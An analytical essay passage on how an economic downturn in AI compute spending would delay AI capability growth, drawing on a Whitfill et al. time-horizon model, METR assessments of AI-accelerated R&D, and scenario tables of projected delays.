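Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of more experiments on algorithms. The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and uses an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the indirect effect is almost as large as the direct one.

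Since γ and λ/β stay fixed, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Both rates are measured on a log scale, so compute that grew 5× a year would grow 2.2× a year, and a time horizon that doubled every 7 months would double every 14.

Under the formula, a given time horizon always requires the same amount of R&D compute, so a recession that delayed that compute by nine months would also delay the capability by nine months, apart from a short adjustment period.

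In this model, AI companies also get less of a buffer from shifting R&D compute from experiments to training. A company that raised training from 9.6% to 50% of its R&D compute could make its largest run 5.2 times bigger, but it would have 45% less compute for experiments. Because fewer experiments would slow its algorithmic progress, the run's effective compute would be only about three times higher.

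### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the fourth step on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the model is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on log scales should give a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

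A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark (R² = 0.906). The line flattened a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which made some sizes more compute-efficient. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The slope implies that ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer.

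This evidence is limited, as the paper acknowledges. It covers only two families, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The test also doesn't cover the second step, the claim that better algorithms require more experimental compute. That claim matters most for a downturn because it is why delays carry over in full.

### A forecast of one-month tasks

Whitfill and colleagues modeled a slowdown using OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information had reported in September 2025. In that forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They project that AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI starts out limited to shorter tasks at that level and more of the progress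 has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Diminishing returns would make the delays even longer. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability would rise from two years to seven.

OpenAI's spending has not slowed so far. It plans to triple spending in 2026, which would buy roughly 4.5 times as much computing power after allowing for better chips. Its planned computing costs have also grown, from $350 billion in a 2025 headline in The Information to $665 billion in a later report by The Decoder, though the two totals may not cover the same costs. These figures don't properly test the forecast, because the projected slowdown is still more than a year away and OpenAI is now short of its revenue target.

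However, the dates already look too late. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated estimates, reports that the time horizon doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. If it kept doubling at that rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach a working month of 167 hours around March 2027. AI would then pass the milestone before OpenAI's projected slowdown began, and the slowdown would delay only AI's ability to do longer tasks.

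The faster growth is also a reason to doubt the model, which assumes that the time horizon and compute both grow at constant rates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three of four measures, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models and began using more reinforcement learning. If progress can speed up without a matching rise in compute growth, it may also slow less than the model predicts when compute growth falls.

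### How fast do algorithms improve?

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss. Better algorithms cut that time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This figure is probably too low because it leaves out improvements in post-training.

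Some of this progress would disappear if compute stopped growing, because certain algorithms help mainly in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique improves efficiency by 1.1× in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by 4× in a run of 10^25. A developer whose runs stayed at 10^20 FLOP would never get the larger gain. Davidson thinks the effect is small when progress is measured by comparing algorithms every few months at close to a company's current scale, which is probably how AI companies measure it.

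### Can AI speed up research without more compute?

The main objection to the model is that it treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. It therefore excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of computers. Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecast would stop applying if this began.

An appendix to their paper adds researchers as a second input. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, if compute growth fell from 5× to 2.2× a year, total research labour, human and AI, would have to grow about eightfold a year to keep progress at its old pace. Hiring people could never increase research labour that fast, but adding AI labour might.

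Two sets of figures published in November 2026 suggest that progress has sped up. One is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

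AI may have had little to do with the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, which let it apply two years of human research at once and quickly use compute it already had. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. If gw is right, the acceleration came from a backlog of ideas and compute, so it is poor evidence that research can speed up without compute.

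Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models better. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In his data, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*.

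The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. METR used internal data and staff interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times and, with a lot of uncertainty, attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

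Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but this comes from informal polls that METR published and gave little weight. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

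Another possible, less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI assistance were a new and separate cause, one might expect some developer to have sped up twice. METR's conclusion deserves more weight because it had access to private data that nostalgebraist lacked, but the public scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

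METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Kaplan's figures, reported by IT之家, support this. They show that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, about a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that a company can stay at the frontier without the largest training runs. But Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at the time, and much of it went to research, so it is unclear whether its progress would still have sped up without that growth.

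### AI researchers need compute too

An AI system that does research needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. A company with a fixed number of chips could run more of these systems only by giving each one fewer experiments or by diverting chips from serving customers.

The effect of slower compute growth on AI progress depends on whether good ideas can replace experiments. If AI systems that do research choose experiments better than people do, a company could learn more from the same compute. But if every promising idea still needs a large trial run, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues list compute for experiments and for running AI researchers among the possible bottlenecks, and note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

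They also estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. It would require each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%. Over ten points, that compounds to 2.4×, compared with the 4× required. Below the threshold, AI assistance makes progress faster for a time, but progress still slows if compute stops growing. The estimate is uncertain and has been rising, so AI could cross the threshold soon. (Whitfill is a co-author, so the paper is not a fully independent check on his model.)

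The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure the full cost of AI research, including experiments. Six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. Human volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 in labour. The two best AI models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that AI was cheaper than people only up to a budget of at most $3,300. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this result probably understates how well AI can do research now.

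METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously bottleneck Anthropic over at least the next year, though it was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic was expanding quickly at the time, so METR was not judging what would happen if Anthropic lost its funding.

### What a downturn would do

The next table shows how long three downturns would delay AI capabilities under three assumptions about algorithmic progress. It assumes that compute would grow 5× a year without a downturn. In the first column of delays, algorithms improve only as fast as growing compute allows. In the other two, they improve at a fixed rate regardless of compute growth, either 3.5× a year or about 12× a year, which is twice as fast on a log scale.

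| Downturn | Algorithms depend on compute growth | Algorithms improve 3.5× a year | Algorithms improve 12× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General recession: spending flat for 1 year | 9 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| Loss of confidence: spending 25% lower for 2 years | 20 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| Both together: spending halves over 3 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

The delays shrink from left to right because better algorithms make up for the lost compute growth sooner. The middle column is sensitive to the estimate of 3.5×. Across that estimate's 95% interval, the delay from a one-year recession ranges from about three to six months.

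If algorithms improved 12× a year, AI would also progress quickly during the slump itself. Effective compute would grow about 18× a year in a spending freeze, roughly as fast as when compute grew 5× a year and algorithms improved 3.5×. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress could therefore offset a complete freeze in spending, as long as the faster progress did not depend on growing compute.

The effect of an ordinary recession would probably fall between the first two columns. Algorithms would keep improving at first, because researchers would still have their existing chips and a backlog of untested ideas, but researchers have never had to sustain the pace of improvement without rapid growth in compute. A long slump would move the result towards the first column as the backlog ran out, unless AI had by then become good enough at research to replace many of the experiments.

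The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of a deeper downturn, in which disappointing revenue leads companies to cut investment sharply. In that case, the first column is more plausible than the third. Investors would be most likely to lose confidence if AI had turned out less useful than they hoped, and such AI would probably also be less useful for AI research. Slower progress would then give investors less reason to return. If AI research did keep speeding up through the slump, better models could bring in new revenue and end the slump sooner.
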